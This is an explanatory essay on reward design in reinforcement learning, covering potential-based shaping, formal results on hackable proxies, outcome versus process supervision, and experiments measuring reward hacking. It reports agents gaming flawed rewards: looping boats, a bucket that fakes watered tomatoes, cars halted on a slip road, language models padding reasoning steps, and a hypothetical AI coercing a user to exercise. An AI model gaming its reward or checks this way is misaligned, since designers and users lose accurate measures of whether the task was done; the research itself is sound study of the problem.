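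### When other extra rewards are safe

As Bahrpeyma correctly explains, the second half of the theorem means that only potential-based extra rewards are safe in every possible environment, though other forms can still be safe in a particular one. In the looping example, a bonus of 5 per lap is not potential-based, but it does no harm at γ = 0.99 because it is below the threshold of 6.4. If the finish were on step 100 instead of step 50, the threshold would drop to about 3.9, and the same bonus would make the agent loop. The designer therefore has to know the distance to the finish to tell whether the bonus is safe.

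The general argument is similar. If an extra reward isn't potential-based, there are two endless routes from the same state that earn different totals of the extra reward. Someone could then choose an original reward that favours the route with the smaller total, but by less than the difference between the totals. Adding the extra reward would then make the other route the better choice.

Partial knowledge of the environment may not help much. Jenner and colleagues consider a designer who knows that certain moves are impossible, such as walking through a wall in a grid, but not how likely the others are. They prove that potential-based shaping is still the only safe kind, provided that whenever two different states can follow a given one, different actions can lead to them. A designer who knows the exact probabilities can safely make other changes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues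 (2022) describe one in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If an action can lead to either of two states by chance, the designer can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for the other, as long as the action's average reward stays the same.

Other methods correct the extra reward as the agent goes along. They matter for novelty bonuses like the one that kept the Pokémon agent watching flowers, since such bonuses are not naturally potential-based. Bahrpeyma describes a method that takes back every bonus before the episode ends. In simple grid worlds, agents with uncorrected bonuses settled on inferior policies. A later method uses the agent's estimates to adjust the bonus so that an action that is worse under the original reward stays worse overall. On Montezuma's Revenge, this method kept the benefit of the novelty bonus, whereas the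 earlier corrections did no better than training without a bonus. The later method's guarantee depends on further assumptions about how training converges.

### Where an episode ends

In the telescoping sum, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) disappears because the episode never ends. Most training episodes end, and the term then depends on the agent's final state, which its actions can influence.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which shaping changes the best behaviour. The agent starts in a state with a potential of 0 and chooses between two end states. One has an original reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the end state with no original reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the totals are 990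 and 109.9.

Setting the potential of every end state to zero fixes this. The shaping then contributes −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, as in an endless episode, and the values return to 0 and 100. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the extra reward on the last step to zero, but that doesn't work, because the states just before the end can have the same mismatched potentials. The 1999 paper does not cover the potential of the goal, so an implementation that follows it may still get this wrong.

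Time limits create end states that a designer may overlook. If training cuts an episode off after 500 steps, the agent's state at that step counts as terminal, and its potential has to be zero for that episode. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. When a network learns the potential during training, the potential is not guaranteed to be zero at the end of an episode unless the designer sets it to zero.

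Setting the final potential to zero can produce rewards that look wrong. If the potential rises as the agent nears the goal and then drops to zero, the agent receives a large penalty for arriving. This penalty cancels the extra rewards the agent collected on the way, and Grześ explains that the guarantee depends on this cancellation. A designer who removes the penalty because it seems to punish success brings the loophole back.

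### What an agent learns in limited training

The theorem compares finished policies. It doesn't predict what an agent will have learned when training stops, and Wiewiora's result helps to explain why. He considered Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return it can expect from each action in each state. After each step it shifts the estimate for the action it took by a fraction of the error

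r + γ × (best estimate in the new state) − (estimate for the action taken)

where r is the reward. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that receives none but whose estimates in each state start higher by that state's potential. For the first learner, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the error through the reward. For the second, the estimate in the new state is higher by Φ(s′) and the estimate for the action taken is higher by Φ(s), which adds the same amount. Given the same experiences, the two learners make the same updates for as long as training lasts.

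Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), but the difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate, even if it sometimes picks at random instead. For such learners, potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting with guesses about how good each state is. Experience gradually corrects any wrong guesses. But a one-sided bonus for progress is given again on every lap, so experience only confirms that circling earns more reward. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks or to arbitrary learning rules.

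Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, initial value estimates that are too low can make the time needed to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Estimates that start high avoid this in environments without randomness, because each attempt that goes worse than estimated lowers an estimate and makes the agent try something else.

The three-state cycle shows how this can happen, if we let the agent stand still and start all its estimates at zero. Suppose the agent first tries standing still in A. It receives a reward of 0.03, so that action now has the highest estimate. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate will then stand in A for ever. The best policy is still to go to the goal. An agent that sometimes acts at random can discover this, but it may take longer than the designer allows.

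Adding 10 to the potentials of A, B and C while leaving the goal's at zero removes this trap. The agent now loses 0.07 by standing still in A and gains about 0.9 for each of the first two steps towards the goal. But it loses 9 on the step into the goal, so if the original reward for the goal is small, the agent will be penalised overall for that step the first time it succeeds. Both versions have the same best policy but could still produce very different agents after a short training run. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko found a similar effect with neural networks in 2025, when adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well shaping worked.

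Even when shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, it may not speed up learning. A badly chosen potential can make that policy harder to find. Bahrpeyma finds that theory only partly explains when shaping helps. One line of work measures the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward, and shows that learning can be much faster when that number is small.

### Potentials that change during training

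The original theorem assumes that the designer fixes the potential in advance. Many newer methods revise it as the agent learns, for example by using the agent's latest estimate of how good each state is. The sum still telescopes if the extra reward uses the current potential when the agent enters a state and that same value when the agent leaves it, even if the potential has since been revised.

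Programs that store past steps and train on them again can break this rule. If the program updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps an old value for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential avoids the mismatch. According to Bahrpeyma, though, the agent then faces a series of tasks with slightly different shaping rewards, and the theorem for changing potentials doesn't cover how well it will learn from them.

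One published method turned advice of any kind into a potential that the agent learned during training. Its 2015 presentation included a proof that the best policy would not change, but in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed that the proof was flawed and the guarantee did not hold. The potentials depended on the action as well as the state, so they shifted the estimates for different actions by different amounts. An agent has to correct for these shifts when it chooses an action, but the method corrected only for the potential's starting value, which was zero, and not for its changes during training.

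The original experiments had not shown the problem. In one of them, the agent crossed a 20-by-20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, with advice that rewarded moving right or down. Behboudian and colleagues repeated this test and also found faster learning, but because the advice was good, the test could not show what bad advice would do. They went on to show that advice could make the agent settle on a worse policy. When they repaired the method so that the guarantee held, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and uses the advice to influence the agent's choice of action, reducing that influence to zero during training.

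### What the theorem protects

A designer can add a potential-based reward to a single reward at the end of a task without changing which policies are best, even if the added reward gives points on every step. A dense reward therefore doesn't have to create a loophole. For example, a soccer robot could earn points for reaching the ball and lose the same points for leaving it, so it would gain nothing by vibrating against the ball.

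But the theorem protects only against distortions introduced by the shaping, so it does not help if the original reward is itself a bad proxy. Bahrpeyma notes that potential-based shaping assumes the designer already knows the correct task reward. In CoastRunners, the original reward was the game's score, which favoured circling. Adding a potential that rose steadily towards the finish line might have helped the boat to learn the course. But circling would still have been the better policy, however steep the potential, because the theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the ranking of policies under the original reward.

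The result would be different if the designer used winning the race as the original reward and the boat's position on the course as the potential. Hitting targets in the lagoon would then earn no reward. The improvement would come from choosing a better original reward, and the theorem gives no method for choosing one.

A minimal reward with a faulty check has the same weakness. If the NetHack agents' dense reward had been potential-based, it would not have changed the difference in reward that the faulty check created between the hallucination trick and finding the real Oracle.

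The problem is more fundamental when the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained on human judgements. Bahrpeyma objects to calling this shaping, because there is no separate, correct reward for the extra signal to leave unchanged. A designer can still add potential-based shaping to the model's scores, but the theorem will then preserve whichever policies score highest, including any that do so because of errors in the model.

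## The theoretical argument for minimal rewards and its limits

The theory of shaping does not determine which original reward a designer should choose. The best-known advice is to reward only the result. The theoretical case for this advice is good, but the mathematics supports a narrower conclusion.

### The case for rewarding only the result

The advice to keep rewards minimal comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they write that a chess-playing agent should be rewarded only for winning, not for subgoals such as taking the opponent's pieces or controlling the centre of the board. Otherwise the agent might learn to take pieces "even at the cost of losing the game". They advise designers to use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved".

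Designers can still give the agent the benefit of what they know. A designer who thinks capturing a queen usually helps can build that into the agent's starting estimates of how good each position is. The agent can correct wrong estimates through experience, but it can't correct a mistaken reward because it has no other measure of success.

Each added term is also an assumption that could be wrong. Suppose every term in a reward function has a 5 percent chance of containing an exploitable mistake, independently of the others. A reward with ten terms then has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one. The claim in the 2026 survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that sparse rewards offer "fewer degrees of freedom" rests on similar reasoning.

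The same survey argues that sparse rewards leave room for methods the designer didn't know about. Its example is move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The survey says the move arose precisely because the reward did not prescribe how to play. A reward for playing the moves that human experts recommend would probably have discouraged it. Move 37 illustrates the argument well, but it is weak evidence because nobody trained a second AlphaGo on a more prescriptive reward to see whether such moves would disappear. AlphaGo had also learned from human games before it played against itself, so the reward for winning was only one influence on its play.

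A dense reward can also follow Sutton and Barto's advice, because it can score every step without prescribing a method. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze loses a point on every step until it escapes. In another, a walking robot earns a reward on each step in proportion to its forward motion.

Other examples in the chapter show that it can be hard to say what one wants. A recycling robot earns +1 for each empty can it collects. If it could drop a can and pick it up again, it could exploit this reward as the vacuum-cleaning robot does by tipping out its dirt. A robot arm earns +1 for each object it moves into place and loses a little for jerky movement. The penalty is consistent with the advice if the designer wants smooth movement for its own sake, but then the designer's goal includes how the arm does the job.

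### Testing the argument on three rooms

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, state formally the test of a safe proxy that the CoastRunners score failed. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected return under each reward function. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

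Two kinds of proxy pass this test easily. A constant proxy gives every policy the same return, so it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, but an agent can't learn anything from it. An equivalent proxy, such as the true objective plus a potential-based shaping reward, ranks all policies in the same order as the true objective.

The paper illustrates hackability with a robot that can clean three rooms, A, B and C. Each clean room is worth 1, but the proxy counts only room A.

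| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean B and C | 0 | 2 |
| Clean A only | 1 | 1 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 and lowers the true return from 2 to 1, so the proxy is hackable. Its only term rewards a result without specifying the method, but the proxy is still flawed because of what the designer left out.

If the designer adds a reward for cleaning room B, the proxy becomes unhackable, at least for a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. A policy with a higher proxy return must clean more of rooms A and B, and at worst it leaves room C uncleaned, which is worth no more than either of them. Adding a term closes a loophole here, so we can't reliably judge a reward's safety by counting its terms.

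A designer can also simplify by giving equal rewards for rooms of unequal value. The paper works through examples of both kinds.

| True values of A, B and C | Proxy rewards for A, B and C | Can a higher proxy return mean a lower true return? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes, for A alone against B and C |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes, for A and B against C alone |

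As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that a designer can leave details out if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that stays in. Andre and Teller followed a similar principle when they made each part of their soccer score outweigh all the lesser parts combined. To apply the rule, though, a designer has to know what she is leaving out and how much it matters.

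### Why almost no proxy is completely safe

The proxy that rewards cleaning rooms A and B is unhackable only if the robot's policy is deterministic. Suppose one robot cleans room A every day. Another chooses at random each morning, cleaning the whole house on 40 percent of days and doing nothing on the rest.

| Policy | Expected proxy return | Expected true return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A every day | 1 | 1 |
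| Clean the whole house on 40 percent of days | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The first robot does better on the proxy and the second does better on the true objective.

Any probability between a third and a half produces the same reversal as 40 percent, because cleaning only A earns half the highest possible proxy return, which is 2, but only a third of the highest possible true return, which is 3. To prevent such reversals, every policy would have to sit at the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both reward functions. Two reward functions with that property rank all policies identically, which makes them equivalent. If policies can randomise in this way, an unhackable proxy is therefore either constant or equivalent to the true objective.

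This short proof doesn't cover most learned policies, which choose at random on each step rather than once at the start. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for these policies with a longer argument based on visit counts. A visit count measures how often a policy takes a given action in a given state, with later visits counted for less. A policy's expected return is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.

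Returns are weighted sums, and the reward function sets the weights. If two reward functions give two things different relative weights, some trade between those things raises the return under one function and lowers it under the other. The proxy for A and B gives room C a weight of zero, so giving up a lot of cleaning in C for a little more in A counts as a gain. A policy without randomness can only trade whole rooms, and there may be no whole-room trade that raises one return and lowers the other. A policy that can adjust its probabilities slightly can make trades of any size, including ones that do.

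The result still holds if we consider only policies whose return is within a margin, however small, of the best, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. Both groups still leave room to adjust the action probabilities slightly in every direction.

### What a designer can leave out

Proxies have a better chance of being unhackable when the set of policies is finite. This is the case for an agent that has finitely many states and actions and always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

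*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to that theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts, plotted as points, all lie on one straight line. The simplest case has only two policies, such as cleaning the house and doing nothing. A proxy that ranks them correctly is equivalent to the true reward, one that ranks them the wrong way round is hackable, and one that treats them as equal is constant. The paper calls the omission minor and the missing condition easy to satisfy. It also proves the more discouraging theorem, about randomised policies, by a different route, so that theorem still holds.

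The 2022 paper defines a simplification of the true objective as a proxy that treats some unequal policies as equal, but never reverses a ranking or separates policies that are truly equal. A designer who cuts a reward down to its essentials would hope to get a simplification, but an unhackable proxy isn't necessarily one.

A designer can't always simplify a reward function by treating some policies as equal. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. For one ranking of the four, a designer could treat the two worst policies as equal but not the two in the middle. Treating any three as equal made the reward constant. The designer can't adjust one policy's return on its own, because rewards attach to actions in states and different policies share those actions.

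The same environment shows a limit to Sutton and Barto's argument, which relies on their reward hypothesis, the idea that everything we mean by a goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, but only 12 correspond to any reward function in this environment. A designer who wanted one of the other 12 could not express it as a reward for actions in states, however many terms she used.

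Leaving terms out does the most harm when the agent has limited resources. The proxy that rewards only cleaning room A gives the robot no reason either to clean B and C or to leave them dirty. If cleaning a room uses battery power worth 0.1 points, the robot does best on the proxy by cleaning A and stopping. This earns 0.9 under the true objective, whereas cleaning the whole house earns 2.7. According to Skalse and colleagues, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that optimising a proxy that omits some of what matters can make the true return arbitrarily low. Their proof assumes that each further improvement in one respect is worth less than the last and requires a larger sacrifice in others.

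Even a reward for winning a board game can leave out something the designer wants. Pasqualini (2022) notes that a win-or-lose reward in Go is the same for every win, so an agent may play moves that give away points. This doesn't matter to a designer who only wants to win, but it could mislead a student who uses the program to find the best move.

### What the theorem says about minimal rewards

The chess example works because the designer wants only to win, and the reward is for winning. This reward is safe because it ranks policies correctly, not because it has only one term. If the designer also cares about something else, a reward for the result alone is a proxy.

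Skalse and colleagues apply this to narrow tasks, such as washing dishes, which people might hope to specify without describing everything else they value. The theorem implies that the reward for such a task is hackable if we treat it as a stand-in for those broader values. They conclude that designers have to prevent hacking by restricting the agent's policies or how hard it optimises, or else use methods that don't optimise a reward.

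The theorem doesn't show that minimal rewards are worse than dense ones, though. A single reversal makes a proxy hackable, even if it involves two policies that training would never produce. The paper calls this definition "arguably too strict" and stresses that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. For example, an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that a policy that solved it might earn a poor dishwashing score. The paper also observed in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, with some care.

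The theorem therefore can't settle the degrees-of-freedom claim that minimal rewards are harder to hack, because it puts nearly all proxies in the same category. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work could take account of how large a reversal is and how likely it is to occur in training.

Flawed simulators have a similar problem, which no reward function can remove, even one that is exactly right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if a simulator and the real environment don't rank all policies identically, and neither makes every policy equally good, then some randomised policy looks better than another in the simulator but is worse in reality.

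The paper also shows how large these reversals can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 on each step and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible return is 10, and the formula in the paper's proof gives a maximum reversal of about 0.09 points in each direction. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100 and the maximum reversal is about 9 points. The possible error grows from about 1 percent of the highest return to about 9 percent because a higher discount factor lets small errors add up over more steps.

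### The case for supervising the process

Supporters of process supervision object to the freedom that allowed move 37. If only the result earns a reward, an agent has no reason to avoid bad methods that achieve it. Rewarding steps that a judge approves of should discourage such methods.

In *The spectrum* (2022), Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, contrasts judging a system by how well it performs with judging whether each part of its work makes sense. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Ought wants AI systems to work similarly, by breaking long tasks into short steps that people can understand and evaluate separately.

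Ought gives two main reasons. One is that the results of some tasks, such as forecasts covering several decades, arrive too late to train on. The other is that any measure of results eventually gives a capable system a reason to game it. Ought argues that a system trained on evaluations will eventually corrupt a sensor or an institution if that is the easiest way to get a good evaluation.

More recently, Sutton and David Silver proposed in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents be trained on measurable results in the world. If a user asked for help with fitness, for example, the reward could depend on heart rate, sleep and step count. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes replied that an AI could earn this reward by forcing the user to exercise under threat of death, or by attaching the user's step tracker to a paint shaker.

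The two examples differ in that the user in the first really does take more steps, though the method is wrong, while in the second the measurement is wrong. Silver and Sutton would also use feedback such as the user's satisfaction to correct the reward over time. Byrnes doubts that such correction will keep working, because an agent good enough at planning could anticipate attempts to change it and work around them.

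The same disagreement arises when researchers train language models to solve mathematics problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise, and a process reward as the sum of scores for the individual steps. A model that makes two mistakes that cancel out gets the full outcome reward. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) cites an advantage of process supervision, which is that it can correct intermediate mistakes even when the final answer is right. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that models can also reach correct answers by memorising patterns. Such shortcuts may fail on a new problem.

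*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that process supervision, which checks each reasoning step, clearly outperformed outcome supervision, which checks only the final answer. It attributes part of outcome supervision's weakness to solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning, but cautions that its set of mathematics problems probably exaggerates this weakness.

### Replies to process supervision

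A score for each step is also a proxy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that process rewards are harder to collect than outcome rewards and easier to hack if the designer specifies them badly. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that a model can learn to imitate only the look of careful reasoning, for instance by inserting logical connectives.

Adding up the step scores creates a loophole. Suppose each correct step earns 1 point and a problem takes five steps. A model that adds twenty true but irrelevant steps earns 25 points instead of 5, much as the boat in CoastRunners earned more by circling than by finishing the race. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* warns that process supervision can produce needlessly long chains of reasoning.

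The survey describes a fix by Cheng and colleagues, who replaced the sum with the minimum. An attempt is then worth only as much as its worst remaining step, so padding can't raise its score. They found that this substantially reduced the hacking. But if the score contained nothing else, a model could do well by writing one safe step and stopping, so the designer would still need to check that the model had solved the problem.

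Ought concedes that training a whole system on its results almost always gives better performance on any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. Training on results has since become common for reasoning too, and according to the survey, the language model DeepSeek-R1 popularised rewards for verifiably correct answers. A commenter on the forum version of Ought's essay suggested that people's limited supervision time might be better used to specify the desired outcome more carefully.

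Process supervision can also rule out good methods that the judge doesn't recognise. A judge who assessed each of AlphaGo's moves by the standards of human play might well have rejected move 37.

### The source of the disagreement

Much of the disagreement is about whether the result can be checked reliably. The rules of chess settle who has won, so a person scoring each move would mostly add mistakes. The tests for GenProg's sorting program were much weaker because they accepted an empty list, though anyone who read the program would have seen the problem. For a forecast about the distant future, there may be no result to check until long after training has ended.

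Process supervision helps when a judge can recognise a bad step more reliably than the available check can detect a bad result. This is plausible for a mathematical argument that ends in an easily guessed number, but less so for Go, where the program may evaluate the position better than the judge does.

The two sides also disagree about tasks in which the method itself matters. Someone who wants to win at chess accepts any legal move, but someone who wants to get fit objects to being threatened, even if the step counter is perfect. A defender of Sutton and Barto can answer that an acceptable method is part of what the user wants, so the reward should cover it, just as their robot arm's reward covers smooth movement. This answer is consistent, but the minimal reward then loses its main attraction, because the designer has to anticipate each unacceptable method and write a term for it. Any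 of those terms could be missing or wrong. A judge who approves each step can object to a method that nobody thought to list, but only if the judge sees it and understands what it will do.

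## Controlled experiments that vary the reward

Researchers can test these arguments by training the same kind of agent on the same task and changing only the reward or only the agent's ability. They need a separate measure of the true objective, because otherwise a high score from gaming the reward looks the same as a high score from doing the task.

### A boat race with a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds with two scores each. The agent trains on a visible reward, while a hidden "performance function" measures how well it does what the researchers want.

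One of these worlds is a simplified CoastRunners. The agent moves a boat square by square around a track and earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The hidden score is the boat's clockwise motion over 100 steps, minus any motion the other way. A boat that repeatedly enters an arrow tile and backs off collects as much reward as one that sails around the track, but it makes no progress.

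Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. With both, the agents learned to earn a high reward by going back and forth. This earned the same reward as racing, whereas in CoastRunners the loop earned more. The agents presumably learned to go back and forth because it takes only two moves, while a lap takes many more.

The paper attributes the fault to a reward that is not potential-based, since the boat loses nothing by backing off a tile. Subtracting 3 points for that move would fix the fault. But the repaired reward would still not be potential-based in the boat's position, because a full lap ends where it began and earns points. The task is to complete laps, so a reward that cancels out over every cycle could not express it.

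In another test world, the agent waters tomatoes and earns a reward on every step for each tomato that looks watered. The reward does not specify how to water them. Both algorithms learned to stand on a square with a bucket that made every tomato look watered.

The experiment had no second reward for comparison. The researchers also ran each algorithm 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, so we can't use the results to estimate how often gaming happens. Later experiments made some of the missing comparisons.

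### Stronger agents with the same flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the strength of the agent while keeping the reward fixed. They used four simulations: motorway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They defined a true objective for each and wrote nine flawed proxies. Some proxies gave too little weight to something that mattered, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured traffic only near a junction. They then trained neural networks of different sizes. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

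As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them. In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars that have to merge onto a motorway. The true objective includes short journey times, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars and slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Suppose ten cars travel at 100 kilometres per hour while one waits on the slip road, for an average of about 91. If the waiting car merges and all eleven slow to 85, the average drops to 85, so the proxy gives a higher reward for keeping the car stopped, even though its passengers never arrive.

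The smaller networks showed no sign of this behaviour. Pan and colleagues conclude that researchers can't rely on extrapolating from weaker agents. Checking whether the proxy and true rewards usually rise together would not have helped much either, because in most cases they did, even in agents that ended up with a lower true reward.

The other four proxies did no harm as the networks grew. In one version of Riverraid, the researchers rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, and treated the game's score as the true objective. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game keeps running, which counts as survival.

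Longer training can also make an agent stronger. Another Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, seemed harmless when the researchers compared network sizes. But when they trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

Some of the reported failures depend on what the researchers chose as the true objective. Larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and they did worse only because the true objective was the patient's costs. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but they lost points for political cost. A designer who cared only about health might prefer the larger network in both cases. The researchers also deliberately chose flawed proxies, so five failures out of nine doesn't estimate how often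 rewards fail in general.

The study supports the claim that stronger agents can exploit flaws that weaker ones do not, but it gives no reason to blame dense rewards. Average speed and journey time both measure the traffic, and the problem was that a stationary car could improve average speed while making journey time much worse.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how people accidentally write flawed rewards. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92 percent had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

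The test task gives an agent 200 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The simplest version gives 1 point on every step when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

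The researchers tried 5,196 reward functions with a simple learning algorithm and ranked them by the agents' true scores. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the reward functions again. If some reward functions were better in general, the rankings would have been similar. But the rank correlation was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated.

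Changing the algorithm made a similar difference. With one of the reward functions, agents trained with the DDQN algorithm spent about 46 steps per episode not hungry, while agents trained with A2C spent almost none. For two of the four algorithms, the simplest reward function was the best of the 107 tested.

Those results mostly reflect how easy a reward is to learn from, since an agent that scores badly may have failed to learn anything. The second half of the study is more relevant to loopholes. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. The researchers then worked out the best policy under each submitted reward function and checked whether it did as well as the best policy under the plainest reward function.

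Sixteen of the 30 participants (53 percent) wrote a reward that did not work in every layout of food and water. Most of the rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but fewer than half did when they were in opposite corners. Almost all the participants added some guidance to their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the plainest reward.

The most common mistake was to rate how good each situation was without considering how the points would add up. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative points for being thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

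Another participant gave 0.5 points for being hungry but not thirsty. This reward worked when the food was nearby but not when it was in the opposite corner. In the smaller of the two grids, the walk could take nine steps, and an agent has only about a 39 percent chance of walking that far without becoming thirsty. It earns more by staying at the water and collecting half a point at a time. The reward was for a useful step towards the goal, but it led the agent to stop there, much as the NetHack agents stayed on the early levels.

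The study also found that people often tuned their rewards to suit one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one standard algorithm. The threshold for "clearly better" was low, an average of four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode, but some differences were far larger. One participant discarded a reward with a total true score of 138,092 under DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

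These results support Sutton and Barto's advice, but the plainest reward could not fail the test because it was the standard for judging the others. The study shows that people often add faults when they add guidance to a correct reward, but it can't show how often they get the basic reward wrong. It also isn't a clean comparison of dense and sparse rewards. The researchers call the plainest reward sparse, but an agent that eats regularly receives it on many of its steps. It differs from the other rewards because it contains no assumptions about how to stay fed.

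### The same maze with different rewards

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) changed only the reward and kept the algorithm and its settings fixed. They registered their main comparisons before running the experiment, so they could not pick the most favorable ones afterwards. They trained 160 agents, with ten runs for each combination of reward, task and field of view.

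The agent must cross a nine-by-nine grid from one corner to the other in at most 324 steps. A line with a single gap blocks the way. In one task the line is a wall, and in the other it is lava, which ends the episode. The agent sees only a small area around itself and has no memory. It receives the basic reward only when it reaches the goal, and the reward is slightly higher for a faster route.

Two of the extra rewards were potential-based, so they leave the best policy essentially unchanged. One used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest open path. A third also used the straight-line distance, but it gave a bonus for moving closer and no penalty for moving back. The table shows the results on the lava task with the wider field of view.

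| Extra reward | Success rate, averaged over training | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| Bonus for getting closer | 0.00 | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |

Agents without an extra reward mostly failed because they never found the gap. The shortest-path potential led agents through it, while the straight-line potential could lead them towards the lava. The advantage of the shortest-path potential over no extra reward was barely statistically significant with the wider view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the narrower one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential did not differ detectably from no extra reward with either view.

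The straight-line potential more than doubled deaths in early training, even though it can't make dying the best policy. Its value is negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where it has to be zero. An agent halfway to the goal therefore gets about 0.5 points for stepping into lava, but at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards have the same discounted total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so only the basic reward differs. But an agent that has rarely reached the goal has little experience of that difference. In a simulator this lengthens training somewhat, but on a real robot the early deaths would matter.

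None of the 20 agents with the one-sided bonus learned either task. They looped instead, returning to an earlier state in almost every episode when they always took the action they rated highest. They collected 11.0 to 11.5 points in bonuses in an episode that ran out of time, while going straight to the goal earns about 2 points in total. The looping agents rarely died, presumably because stepping into lava would have ended the bonuses.

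Looping alone doesn't prove that an agent is gaming its reward. When agents with no extra reward always chose their highest-rated action, they also looped in every lava-task run that timed out, and they earned nothing by it. An agent without memory that always picks the same action in a given state has to repeat itself once it returns to that state. The accumulated bonus shows that the other loops were profitable.

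Some agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck as well. On the wall task with the narrower view, all ten agents without an extra reward learned, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential never did. In those three runs, episodes that ran out of time earned more points before discounting than episodes that reached the goal. One suspected cause was the small reward an agent gets for standing still when the potential is negative. The researchers raised the potential so that agents lost points for standing still, but two of ten new runs still failed, and they don't know why.

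Khabibullaev and Dandekar used one algorithm with its default settings on two small tasks. The shortest-path potential also requires a complete map, which designers of harder tasks often don't have. But because only the reward changed, the study is strong evidence that two extra rewards based on the same distance can have very different effects.

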